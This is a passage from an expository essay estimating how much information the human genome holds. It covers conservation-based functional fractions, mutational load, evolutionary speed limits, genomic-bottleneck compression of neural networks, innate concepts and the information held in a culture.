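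Rands and colleagues studied insertions and deletions, mutations that add or remove letters of DNA. Where these do no harm, they are scattered at random, and the distances between neighbouring ones follow a predictable curve. The researchers aligned the genomes of two species and found many more long stretches without insertions or deletions than the curve predicts. They took the excess to be functional sequence.

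Humans and mice share about 69 million constrained letters, or 2.2 per cent of the human genome. Humans and horses, which have diverged less, share about 111 million. Species gain and lose functional sequence as they evolve. Half of the non-coding part turns over in roughly 130 million years, compared with more than a billion years for the protein-coding part. Rands and colleagues extrapolated this trend back to zero divergence, in effect comparing humans with themselves, and estimated that 8.2 per cent of the human genome is functional, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2. The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional sequence stays constant and that each class of it turns over at a single rate. They acknowledge that the second assumption is only approximately true and that the range leaves out errors of this sort.

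Comparisons of many species at once give different estimates of how much of the human genome is constrained. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* compared humans with 33 other mammals and found about 7 per cent in constrained stretches. The Zoonomia project compared 240 species of placental mammals letter by letter. One of its papers, *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, reports that about 13 per cent of the human genome is under some constraint, but that only 3.53 per cent of letters, about 101 million, pass a strict statistical test individually. The second figure is lower because researchers can tell from the overall pattern that many letters change too slowly without being able to identify each one.

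A comparison of many mammals misses sequence that acquired its function recently. The same Zoonomia paper also selects the letters most constrained across 43 primates, about as many as it found across all the mammals, and the two sets share less than half their letters (calculated here). *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* reports that about 5.1 per cent of the genome lies in stretches constrained among primates. Some of the regulatory stretches are constrained only in primates, and genetic data from 141,456 people suggest that selection is still removing harmful changes in them.

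Estimates that use both kinds of evidence fall in between. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* combined 22 kinds of annotation, including conservation and biochemical signals, and classed 33.3 per cent of the genome as functional.

The table gives each share in megabytes, at 2 bits per letter (calculated here). The last row is a share of the 2.85 billion letters that Zoonomia scored.

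| What counts as functional | Share of genome | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Some biochemical event in at least one type of cell | 80% | 620 |
| Predicted from 22 annotations combined | 33.3% | 258 |
| Some constraint across 240 mammals | about 13% | 101 |
| Insertions and deletions harmful in humans today | 8.2% | 64 |
| Constrained stretches across 34 mammals | 7% | 54 |
| Constrained stretches across 239 primates | 5.1% | 40 |
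| Single letters significantly constrained across 240 mammals | 3.53% | 25 |

A DNA sequence may be functional even if the order of its letters holds no information. In an abstract for the *Human genome meeting 2016*, the biologist Dan Graur distinguished "literal" DNA, in which selection acts on the order of the letters, from "indifferent" DNA, in which it acts only on whether the sequence is present. For example, a spacer that keeps two other sequences the right distance apart would be indifferent. However long the spacer is, describing it takes only a few bits, to give its length. So the 80 per cent could be an accurate count of the DNA that does something and still be a very poor guide to how many bits the genome contains.

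### How many harmful mutations a population can bear

Mutational load, the loss of fitness caused by harmful mutations, also caps the functional share, and this method needs no comparison between species. Everyone is born with new mutations, and selection has to remove the harmful ones about as fast as they arise, or they would pile up over the generations. The larger the functional share, the more of the new mutations are harmful and the heavier the load.

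*The Case for Junk DNA* puts the number of new mutations at 70 to 150 per generation. An old rule holds that a population can bear only about one harmful mutation per generation. One harmful mutation in about a hundred would mean that only about 1 per cent of the genome's letters matter. More recent models allow several slightly harmful mutations per generation. Statistical estimates of their number range from 2.1 to 10, which raises the limit to about 10 per cent of the genome, or 78 megabytes.

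In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, tried to calculate the most information the genome can hold. He reasoned that removing a harmful mutation takes one death, however mild the mutation is, because a milder one spreads to more people before it kills somebody. If half of all children die without reproducing, selection can supply 1 bit of information per generation. Copying errors hit about one letter in 100 million, so selection can protect about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per letter.

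Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check this, and it gave a different answer. Wei Dai rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information a population could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would leave room for the entire genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay asking readers not to cite the calculation.

The trouble is probably the assumption that removing each harmful mutation takes one death. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so some children get many harmful mutations and others few, and one death can remove several at once. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) give a formula for how much information weak selection can maintain. In large populations, this amount scales with the inverse square of the mutation rate, as in Wei Dai's simulation. They credit that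 special case to Chris Watkins, a computer scientist. The formula allows less in smaller populations, such as the human one. But for typical populations the amount is still much greater than the size of the genome, so they suggest that the genome's size or some other factor is the tighter limit.

This removes one reason for thinking that the genome can't hold more than 25 megabytes. As the wiki article *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* points out, it doesn't show that the genome does hold more.

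Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, went at the problem from the other end and asked how fit the fittest person would have to be. People carry different numbers of harmful mutations, so their fitness varies. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues found that the logarithm of fitness has variance

n × u × s

where n is the number of functional sites, u the rate of harmful mutation at each and s the harm one mutation does. If the functional share were too large, the luckiest people would need an absurd number of children.

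If 80 per cent of the genome were functional and every letter in it mattered, 80 of every 100 new mutations might be harmful. If each one lowered fitness by 1 per cent, the fittest person among 10,000 would have about 20 times the average number of surviving children. If each lowered it by 0.1 per cent, that person would have about 3 times the average, which is not unusual (illustrative figures, calculated here). The load argument therefore depends on how harmful a typical mutation is, and it hardly limits the functional share if mutations have very small effects. Hledík and colleagues cite the paper for this conclusion. The evidence against 80 per cent comes from evolutionary constraint.

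### Why a functional letter carries less than two bits

Multiplying the number of functional letters by 2 overestimates the bits needed, because often several letters would work equally well in a given place. A gene for a protein lists the protein's building blocks, called amino acids, using three letters for each. Three letters can form 64 combinations, so specifying one combination takes 6 bits. Only one combination stands for the amino acid methionine, so specifying methionine takes all 6 bits. Six combinations stand for leucine, so specifying leucine takes only log₂(64/6), or 3.4 bits, which is 1.1 bits a letter (calculated here). The number is lower still if another amino acid would work equally well in the same place.

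The general measure is functional information:

functional information = −log₂(share of all possible sequences that do the job)

If one sequence in 1,024 performs a given function, the functional information is 10 bits, however long the sequences are. *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) defined genetic information in much the same way, as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would occur by chance.

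Specifying one exact gene network can take many more bits than specifying that it works well. *Evolution enhances mutational robustness and suppresses the emergence of a new phenotype* (2020) simulated model networks, in which genes switch one another on and off, and scored how well each one worked. There are about 10^145 possible networks, so specifying one of them takes 482 bits. About one random network in 10^16 scored 0.99 or better, so the functional information of a top network is only 53 bits (both bit counts calculated here). The other 429 or so bits distinguish between the roughly 10^129 networks that work about equally well.

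The 53-bit figure depends on the required score of 0.99 as well as on the network. Most random networks scored close to zero, and the number of networks fell roughly exponentially as the score rose, so a lower threshold would take fewer bits. When the researchers let networks evolve, fitness rose steadily at first, then far more slowly near the maximum, where networks are very rare.

Hledík and colleagues extend the idea to letters that selection influences but doesn't fix. They compare each genome's probability with and without selection, and take the average logarithm of the ratio. A letter that selection fixes contributes 2 bits. If selection rules out C and T but favors neither A nor G, the letter contributes 1 bit. If selection makes one letter only slightly more likely than the others, it may contribute a hundredth of a bit.

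By this measure, 64 megabytes overstates the information in the 8.2 per cent. Rands and colleagues detect stretches where adding or removing a letter does harm, but swapping one letter for another there may often be harmless. At an average of 1 bit a letter, the 8.2 per cent would hold 32 megabytes (an illustrative figure, calculated here).

There may also be information in the other 92 per cent. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population in which 1,000 genes each had a slightly better version. Selection was so weak that each gene carried only 0.088 bits, and a comparison of species might well not have detected it, but together the genes carried 88 bits. If the unconstrained part of the human genome carried just a hundredth of a bit per letter, that would add 28 million bits, or 3.6 megabytes, and a tenth of a bit per letter would add 36 megabytes (calculated here). Many human traits, such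 as height, depend on thousands of small genetic effects, so this is a real possibility, but nobody has measured it. The genome probably contains tens of megabytes, which have to specify the liver and the immune system as well as the mind.

### How fast selection can add information

Even if the genome has room for information about human nature, it won't contain that information if evolution has not had time to put it there. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor 5 to 8 million years ago, according to Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace*. At an assumed 25 years per generation, that is 200,000 to 320,000 generations.

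Kimura, a population geneticist, tied the rate at which a species accumulates genetic information to the reproductive loss that selection causes. When a better form of a gene replaces an older one, carriers of the older form have fewer surviving offspring, and a species can sustain only so much of this loss. Kimura's value of 0.199 for the loss gives a rate of about 0.29 bits a generation (calculated here by converting his natural units to bits). He estimated that animals had accumulated around 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, which fits this rate if a generation lasted a little over a year on average.

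In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit, first published in 1995, on how fast selection can add information. If a couple has N children on average and only two survive to breed, selection can add at most log₂(N/2) bits per generation. That is 1 bit for four children and 2 bits for eight.

Worden counts the information in bodies and behaviour, not in the DNA itself. If half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained 1 bit. It also gains 1 bit if the spread of body weights halves, from 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5. In practice he expects a slower rate. His hypothetical example is a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify, raises fitness by 20 per cent and evolves in ten steps of 4 bits. Each step takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so the species gains about 0.03 bits a generation.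 Waiting for the right mutations to occur would make the rate lower still.

The physicist David MacKay calculated a far higher rate in 1999, and Worden wrote his paper to refute it. In MacKay's model each letter of the genome is either good or bad, fitness is the number of good letters, and the fitter half of the children survive. Suppose the genome has 10^8 letters, half of them good. Sexual reproduction gives each child a different mixture, so the number of good letters varies between children by about 5,000 either way. Removing the worse half, which is 1 bit of selection, raises the average by about 4,000 good letters (calculated here). At that pace every letter would be good in about 12,500 generations, or about 300,000 years (calculated here), which is hard to reconcile with animals having evolved for half a billion years.

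Worden objects that fitness does not add up like this. An enzyme with half its letters right does not work half as well. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme in it fails, so he thinks fitness must at least be a product of many terms. This is persuasive for a new organ or a new protein, but less so for small adjustments to something that already works, because a product of numbers close to 1 behaves much like a sum. In the 1,000-gene simulation by Hledík and colleagues, each good gene multiplies fitness by a constant, and very little selection was still enough to maintain the 88 bits. MacKay's model would fail for a genome in which most improvements are useless without others, and how common such improvements are has to be found by experiment.

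Hledík and colleagues prove a more general bound:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies between individuals, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones. The factor N makes the bound far looser than Kimura's or Worden's. According to the paper, the older limits assumed that selection drives evolution without any help from chance. In a finite population, every new variant eventually spreads to everyone or disappears, even if it doesn't affect fitness. Very strong selection spreads a variant that would probably have disappeared by chance, and it yields only 1 bit per unit of C. Weak selection only slightly changes the odds of which variant spreads, and it can yield up to N bits per unit of C.

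Kimura later published a limit that grows with population size. In *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population* (1995), he calculated that in large mammals the number of genes that can improve at the same time is less than 5 per cent of the effective population size (roughly, the number of individuals who breed). For an effective population of 10,000, the limit is about 500 genes. In the talk slides *Precision of adaptation*, Watkins also concludes that sexual evolution has a much higher capacity than asexual evolution, but that a species can use this capacity only by spreading its information over many places in the genome.

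For humans, Hledík and colleagues use an effective population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, which gives 600 bits a generation. At that rate, selection could accumulate information equal to a tenth of the genome in a million generations. They consider this unlikely to have happened, because some selection was strong and therefore inefficient, and because changing conditions may have undone earlier adaptations.

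### What could have changed since the split from chimpanzees

The three rates allow very different amounts of new information over 200,000 to 320,000 generations (calculated here).

| Limit | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura, 1961 | 0.29 | 7 to 12 kilobytes |
| Worden, taking 1 bit | 1 | 25 to 40 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, with their example figures | 600 | 15 to 24 megabytes |

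Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes provides a check on the largest figure. They are about 99 per cent alike. If every difference were a single changed letter, a file listing the 31 million differences and their positions would take about 37 megabytes. If the differences fell evenly across the genome, about 3 megabytes of that file would cover the constrained 8.2 per cent (calculated here). That is probably too high, because constrained sequence changes more slowly than the rest. Roughly half of all the differences arose on the chimpanzee side, so a bound of 15 to 24 megabytes is no help, since it would allow almost every change on the human side to be an adaptation.

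Human accelerated regions are an exception to the slow change. These stretches of the genome have changed ten times faster than the expected rate in other mammals, according to UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025). Researchers at UCSF tested the regions' effects in artificial neurons grown from human and chimpanzee cell lines, and concluded that they give humans an edge in brain development. But in a different kind of comparison, reported in the Scientific American article, Chung-I Wu and colleagues found that the evolution of genes expressed in the human brain has slowed overall.

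Worden draws the strongest conclusion. He supposes, for illustration, that animal evolution added a tenth of a bit per generation to the brain's design over 100 million generations, which gives a rough upper limit of 10 million bits for the design of any animal brain. Because the human brain has grown rapidly for only about 2 million years, he thinks it shares about 99 per cent of its design with other primates' brains and owes its abilities mainly to having more of the same circuits. On this view, language must have reused existing abilities.

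Worden also uses the limit against Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues, who argue that language began less than 200,000 years ago with a single event that gave people "merge", the operation that joins two elements into a unit and can then apply to its own output. He assumes that merge needed at least 24 bits of new brain design. The chance that one of the roughly 10,000 people then breeding would get all 24 bits right is 2^13 × 2^−24, or about 1 in 2,000, so he rejects the account. But that is the chance in one generation. If each of the 8,000 generations in 200,000 years had the same chance, about four people would have got merge (calculated here). The argument would work if merge needed 50 bits, but nobody knows how many it needed.

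The speed limits matter to the idea that children are born with all the concepts their words will name. If the 40,000 concepts all evolved since the split, Worden's limit of 1 bit a generation would leave 5 to 8 bits to define each, even if evolution had done nothing else in that time. Just telling 40,000 concepts apart takes more than 15 bits for each. The bound from Hledík and colleagues would leave 3,000 to 4,800 bits for each (calculated here), which is ample. A nativist who accepts Worden's limit can still say that the concepts are much older than humans, which is plausible for "mother" and "water" but not for "mortgage".

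## How a small genome specifies a large brain

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that the human genome is too small to contain the brain's wiring diagram, so it must contain rules for growing one. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses. Identifying the neuron at the far end of one synapse takes about 37 bits, so a list of all the connections takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or roughly 460 terabytes. The genome holds less than a gigabyte. Zador called this limit on what the genome can specify the genomic bottleneck.

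*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from Zador's laboratory, gives slightly different figures. It counts only the cortex and rounds to 10^15 bits for the wiring and 10^9 for the genome. If the genome holds 6.2 billion bits, Zador's list is about 600,000 times too long for it, and no plausible correction closes that gap. Leaving out the order of each neuron's synapses would save only 8.5 of the 37 bits per synapse. If neurons could connect only to their 10,000 nearest neighbours, each synapse would still take 13 bits. Even the lungfish genome Zador mentions, which is more than 40 times as long as ours, would be too short by a factor of about 15,000 (calculated here).

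However, Zador's list gives only an upper bound, and proving that the wiring won't fit in the genome would take a lower bound. The wiring might be regular enough to have a short description. It might also be partly random, and the genome wouldn't have to specify the random part.

Hiesinger and Hassan (2018) point out that the brains of identical twins differ considerably in structure, though how much of that comes from the environment is unclear. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome has about 2,000 times the capacity needed to record whether each pair of them is connected (calculated here). Its wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next, but even genetically identical worms differ in some of their connections.

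### What a wiring rule looks like

The simplest rule tells each neuron to connect to its four nearest neighbours. It takes a few dozen bits and wires a grid of any size, though Zador doubts that such a nervous system would be very interesting. He also gives a short rule with an interesting result, which is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. Finding that network would take a great deal of computing, as calculating the millionth digit of π does.

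Biological wiring rules seem to depend largely on cell types. Suppose the genome gives, for each pair of types, the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a neuron of the other. The retina has about 100 types, so its table would have 10,000 entries and take 10 kilobytes at 8 bits each. The table would be the same size if the retina were a thousand times larger. But the table grows with the square of the number of types, and with 10,000 types it would take 100 megabytes, which is probably more than the genome's entire functional content (calculated here).

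The genome can describe the connections between neurons more briefly by using marker molecules on the surfaces of cells. A growing axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's signals) can use the markers on other cells to find its destination. If there were 200 markers, the genome would need to specify which of them each type of neuron carries and how strongly each marker attracts each other one. For 10,000 types, that comes to about 290 kilobytes (an illustrative figure, calculated here). However, this method can't produce many of the possible tables of connections.

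Other rules specify how a network grows. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets grew small networks from genomes of 54 numbers. The numbers set how simulated cells release three chemical signals, how the signals spread and suppress one another, the concentrations at which a cell divides or becomes a neuron, and how its axon follows the chemicals. Growth starts from one cell, and the same genome always produces the same network. *MorphoNAS* (2025), which introduced the system, evolved a genome that grew a target network of 31 neurons and 87 connections.

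The rule saves no bits at that size. Its 54 numbers take 432 bits at 8 bits each, and a plain list of the 87 connections takes about 410 (calculated here). A growth rule saves bits only when the network is much larger than the rule, as a brain is.

Medvid and colleagues also tested 50,000 random genomes on a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 time steps. About 95 per cent of the networks averaged fewer than 200 steps, and 769 averaged 475 or more. One random genome in 65 therefore worked almost perfectly, so the functional information for this task is only about 6 bits (calculated here). The networks' success depends mostly on the simulated chemistry, which the 54 numbers don't include.

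### Compressing a trained network

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that performs a task without any training. They used two artificial neural networks, a large one that does the task and a small one that serves as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the surface markers on cells. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces the large network.

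The researchers alternated between training the two networks. In each round, they trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, and used the small one's output as the large network's new starting point. After 500 rounds, they tested the large network as the small one had generated it, with no further training. They varied the size of the small network to see how much they could compress the large one and still have it do the task.

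The table gives results for two image tasks, recognising handwritten digits and sorting small colour photographs into ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. Guessing would score 10 per cent on both.

| Task | Numbers in the large network | Numbers in the small network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
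| Digits | 636,010 | 1,353 | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 9,378 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| Photographs | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated connection strengths for the digit task, the score fell to chance. The small network had therefore captured which neurons connect to which, not just the overall distribution of strengths.

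The networks for two video games could be compressed even more. The one for BeamRider, a shooting game, has 3.3 million connection strengths, and after being compressed by a factor of about 3,500 it still played almost perfectly without training. The network for a simulated running cheetah has only 6,092 numbers, and compressing it 4.9-fold gave nearly full performance from the start. Cheetahs trained without compression often found odd ways to move forward, such as tumbling or sliding on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, all the cheetahs did badly at first, but those that started from the compressed network recovered much faster.

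The compressed networks helped with learning some new tasks but not others. A network that started from the compressed digit network learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connection strengths. Starting from the compressed photograph network helped with reading house numbers as much as copying the full network did, although it passed on 92 times fewer parameters. Copying only the first two layers through the small network worked better than copying them directly, but copying only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The early layers seem to detect features common to many images, while the last layers are specific to the categories the network was trained on.

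The photograph network started at a higher score and then improved along the same curve as a random network that had reached that score by training, so compression did not make it learn faster.

### How far the compression results carry over to brains

A compression ratio depends on how wasteful the original network was. Shuvaev and colleagues note that researchers can often delete 90 per cent of a network's connections with little loss, and 636,010 numbers is a lot for reading digits. The 4.9-fold ratio for the cheetah may reflect the small size of its original network more than the demands of running.

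The brain would need far more compression than any of these networks. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Alexei Koulakov, one of the paper's authors, puts the cortex at 280 terabytes and the required compression at 400,000-fold, which he says technology cannot yet match. In principle the method could achieve this, because labels for N neurons need only log₂ N digits, so the smallest possible genome for a network grows with the logarithm of its size. Whether a genome that small could produce anything useful depends on the task.

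The training method also uses more information than evolution can. The small network learns directly from the connection strengths that the large one acquired through training. Animals don't pass on their synapses, as the paper acknowledges, and natural selection works only with information about which animals survived. The experiments show that short descriptions of competent networks exist, but they are much weaker evidence that natural selection could find such descriptions.

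### Later experiments with chance and growth

In Shuvaev and colleagues' model, one genome produces exactly one network. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the table of cell types, with an average strength and a spread for each pair of types, and draws each connection at random from its pair's distribution. The random version did better than the deterministic one on digits and photographs at high compression, but worse at mild compression. In simulated running tasks, performance fell gradually as the researchers reduced the number of cell types, then steeply at around 16. Among 100 random networks drawn from one genome, some coped much better than others when the researchers lengthened the simulated animal's legs.

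A genome can also save bits by reusing the same module. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks out of identical modules, each of which had to remember a stream of binary digits one step further back than the last. Training the links between modules directly adds 6,400 trained numbers for each new module of 80 neurons. When a small network generated the links instead, the count hardly grew as the task got harder. The generated links were also very similar from one module to the next, and at smaller module sizes they withstood random damage better than directly trained links. But some of the small networks took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

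An animal also has to function while its brain is still growing. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) evolved one small generator that takes the animal's age as an input and produces the wiring for that age. They tested it on two model nervous systems, one based on a young fish, that had to swim with a moving pattern or towards a light. Generators evolved at a single age mostly failed at other ages. Generators evolved at three ages often performed well at the ages in between, even though the wiring changed substantially. The researchers specified where each neuron sits, when it appears and how quickly it responds. A genome must specify these too, so the generator's task is easier.

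A genome also has to specify how the brain learns, and this may be harder to compress. Medvid and colleagues note that an earlier attempt by Palm and colleagues to pass learning rules through a bottleneck performed poorly. In their own experiments, learning after growth improved many already competent networks but did almost nothing for the bad ones.

### Whether the genome is a cap at all

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, argued that the design of the brain fits in tens of megabytes, because the genome is so repetitive that it compresses well. The biologist PZ Myers objected that genes do nothing without cells, chemistry and an environment, so nobody could work out a brain from its genome alone, however small the compressed file. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) argues along similar lines that the genome encodes processes rather than the organism itself, and that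 the body results from how these processes interact with one another and with their surroundings. Developing nervous systems, for example, produce too many connections and then keep those that prove useful.

Kurzweil's figure is best understood as a conditional description length, the number of bits needed by a recipient who already has a living egg cell, a womb and the laws of physics. Myers is right that the genome file is useless without these, just as "number 1,873 on the list" is useless without the list of languages. But they may still add few bits of information about people, and each needs to be considered separately.

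Physics and chemistry add no bits to the specification, because they are the same for every species and a reasoner trained on technical data already knows them. The reasoner would still need an extremely long computation to get from a genome to a brain.

The egg's contribution is harder to estimate. The egg starts with proteins and other molecules in particular places, which the genome in its nucleus did not make. But the mother's genome made most of them, and it is nearly the same as her child's. If an egg had 10,000 kinds of molecule and the amount and position of each took 20 bits to specify, that would add 25 kilobytes (an illustrative figure, calculated here). Nobody has measured the real number, but it would have to be about a thousand times larger than this to match the genome's functional content.

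Chance adds an enormous number of bits to any particular brain. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) explains that random variation in development and gene activity makes brains differ in ways the genome alone cannot predict. But these bits differ from person to person, so they can't be the source of anything all people share.

The size of the genome limits what people can share by inheritance, but what they share altogether may be much larger because they also learn from similar environments. Every child grows up among people with faces and solid objects that fall when dropped, so all adults can know about these things even if the genome contains no information about them. The genome also doesn't limit what one adult knows, so Landauer's estimate that an adult remembers 125 megabytes can be right even though it probably exceeds all the functional information in the genome.

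Kurzweil's estimate of tens of megabytes agrees with estimates from evolutionary constraint, which are better evidence for the number than compression. A lossless compressor has to preserve every letter, whether or not it matters, and it compresses old repeated sequences poorly because mutations have made the copies differ. Both estimates cover the whole body, so the brain's part must be smaller.

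### Room for innate concepts

Size alone doesn't rule out Fodor's position that children are born with all their concepts. The best guess for the meanings of 40,000 words is 12 million bits (1.5 megabytes), which would fit in a genome with tens of megabytes of functional content.

But those bits are only coordinates, and a newborn with the concept of a cat would also need circuits that recognise cats. As a rough guide, the small network that generated the photograph sorter has 14,958 numbers for ten categories, or about 24,000 bits per category at 16 bits each. At that rate 40,000 concepts would take 120 megabytes (calculated here), probably more than the genome has. The real figure should be lower, since categories can share most of their early processing, though the network was wrong about a quarter of the time. Whether Fodor's concepts fit in the genome therefore depends on how much of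 a concept a child has to be born with.

### The problem of addressing a learned concept

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different difficulty in his essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Suppose that fearing death helps people survive and reproduce. If each person learns the concept of death through experience, the concept is stored in a pattern of synapses that forms after the genome is fixed. The genome cannot refer to that pattern, so it cannot attach fear to it directly.

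A programmer has the same trouble with an artificial network that starts from random connection strengths. Before training, she can't write code that penalises the network whenever it represents death, because she doesn't know which units will represent it, or whether any single unit will.

A genome has ample room for the 37 bits needed to pick out one neuron. But if the right neuron depends on each person's experience, no fixed 37 bits can identify it in everyone. A genome of any length would then carry almost no information about which neuron is the right one.

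The argument depends on the assumption that learned concepts end up in unpredictable places. In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments, the small network could set connections deep inside the large one because each neuron kept the same label from one round to the next. Brains have some of this regularity too. Zador points to the fusiform face area, a region of the cortex that specialises in faces. People who lose it have lasting trouble processing faces. If face processing reliably ends up in roughly the same place, the genome could specify connections to that place in advance. This might work for a broad category such as faces, but hardly for "mortgage", and not for any particular person's face.

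### Innate circuits that teach the rest of the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, accepts that the cortex learns most of its content from scratch, but describes how genes could still influence it. He proposes that the genome builds separate circuits, mainly in the brainstem and hypothalamus, that steer the learning parts of the brain. These circuits have their own simple detectors. When a detector fires, it triggers a reaction such as alarm or pleasure and sends a training signal to the rest of the brain, which links the reaction to whatever the cortex was representing at that moment. The genome therefore doesn't need to specify where the cortex represents a concept.

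Such detectors could take very few bits to specify. A crude face template with 100 points at 3 bits each takes 300 bits, and a thousand detectors of that size would take about 38 kilobytes (illustrative figures, calculated here). The circuits that carry out the reactions would need additional bits.

A simulated fly has shown this kind of learning. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a map of an adult fly's nervous system to build an untrained simulated network of 172,433 neurons, which they connected to a simulated body. The fly found its way around obstacles to nearly every source of odour. When the researchers let dopamine, a chemical that acts as a teaching signal, weaken certain synapses, the fly began to avoid an odour it had approached. This mechanism works without specifying in advance which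 odour will turn out to be bad. The learning became specific to the right odour only after they rescaled one class of synapse. The result shows what the wiring can do, but not how much of it came from the genes, because the map came from an adult and may include the effects of experience.

Behaviour soon after birth is better evidence about genes, and simple detectors could explain much of it. Mice defend themselves against a looming shape, and rats avoid the smell of fox urine. Both triggers are close to raw sensory input, so the genome can specify them without referring to anything learned. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them when they first see them. Zador regards this as innate scaffolding, to which each individual adds the faces it meets. A template that draws a newborn's gaze towards faces would produce the preference,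 and the cortex could learn from the faces it then sees. Telling faces apart seems to require more than a template, unless infants learn to do it within their first hours.

Lachi and colleagues describe an experiment that rules out learning more thoroughly. Researchers blocked all neural activity in fish while they developed. Once the activity returned, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw. Their circuits must have formed without any experience, or even the spontaneous activity that might otherwise train a brain before birth.

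Burrowing is harder to explain with simple detectors, because some burrows look planned. Oldfield mice dig long burrows with an emergency exit, while closely related deer mice dig simpler ones without one. Oldfield pups raised by deer mice still grow up to dig burrows like those of their genetic parents. The genes could produce the exit without encoding anything about escape, by specifying how long the mouse keeps digging and when it turns upwards.

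This solution doesn't work for envy or pride, because they are triggered by beliefs about what other people have or think, and no smell or shape reliably marks such a belief. Perhaps the steering circuits use cues that nobody has identified, such as another person's gaze or tone of voice, and learning extends the reaction from the cue to the belief. In that case, the genome supplies a few bits for the cue and the rest come from growing up among people. The size of the genome doesn't limit how many bits a child learns this way.

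## The size of a culture and its institutions

Most of what children learn from the people around them is culture. D'Andrade (1981), in *The Cultural Part of Cognition*, describes culture as a pool of information that each generation passes to the next. He uses the anthropologist E. B. Tylor's 1871 list of its contents, which includes knowledge, belief, art, law, morals and custom. Other animals' pools are small and stay about the same size, but the human pool has been growing rapidly for 50,000 years.

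A culture contains more information than any one member remembers because people specialise. The midwife, for example, doesn't know how to mend a roof. It contains less than the sum of its members' memories because they share much of what they know, starting with their language.

### Counting a village

If everyone in a group knows the same s bits, and each of n people also knows u bits that nobody else knows, then

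total = s + n × u

The total knowledge in a culture is what everyone shares, counted once, plus what each person alone knows. Much knowledge is shared by only some people, such as the members of a family or trade. If ten people know the same thing, each contributes a tenth of it to the total.

Take a village of 500 adults, each of whom remembers 10^9 bits, which is Landauer's estimate for one person. Suppose that 40 per cent of each villager's memory is common to the whole village, another 40 per cent is common to a group of ten, and the last 20 per cent is hers alone. (The shares are assumptions and the results are calculated here.)

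| Who knows it | Bits in each memory | Distinct bits in the village |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 villagers | 400 million | 0.4 billion |
| A group of ten | 400 million | 20 billion |
| One person | 200 million | 100 billion |
| **Total** | 1 billion | 120.4 billion |

Together, the villagers know about 15 gigabytes, which is 120 times what one villager knows and about a quarter of the sum of their individual memories, 62.5 gigabytes.

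More than four-fifths of the 15 gigabytes is information that only one person has, and much of that is details such as where they left a ladder. Few people would call this culture, and excluding it leaves about 2.6 gigabytes. If culture means only what everybody in the village knows, it is 50 megabytes, and even that includes things that people learn everywhere. The choice of definition can therefore change the estimate 300-fold, far more than any likely error in Landauer's figure would.

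A larger total doesn't necessarily mean a richer culture. If the villagers stopped teaching one another and filled their memories with private experiences instead, the total would go up.

The anthropologist John Roberts studied this kind of variation. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *John Milton Roberts* (2024), he was the first to document systematically, in 1951, that households differ in culture, and he encouraged anthropologists to recognise that every social group has its own culture. "The Self-Management of Cultures" (1964) discusses the role of culture in processing information. Individuals in the same small group also differed in how much they knew about the group's activities. This supports the middle row of the table but doesn't provide a number of bits for it.

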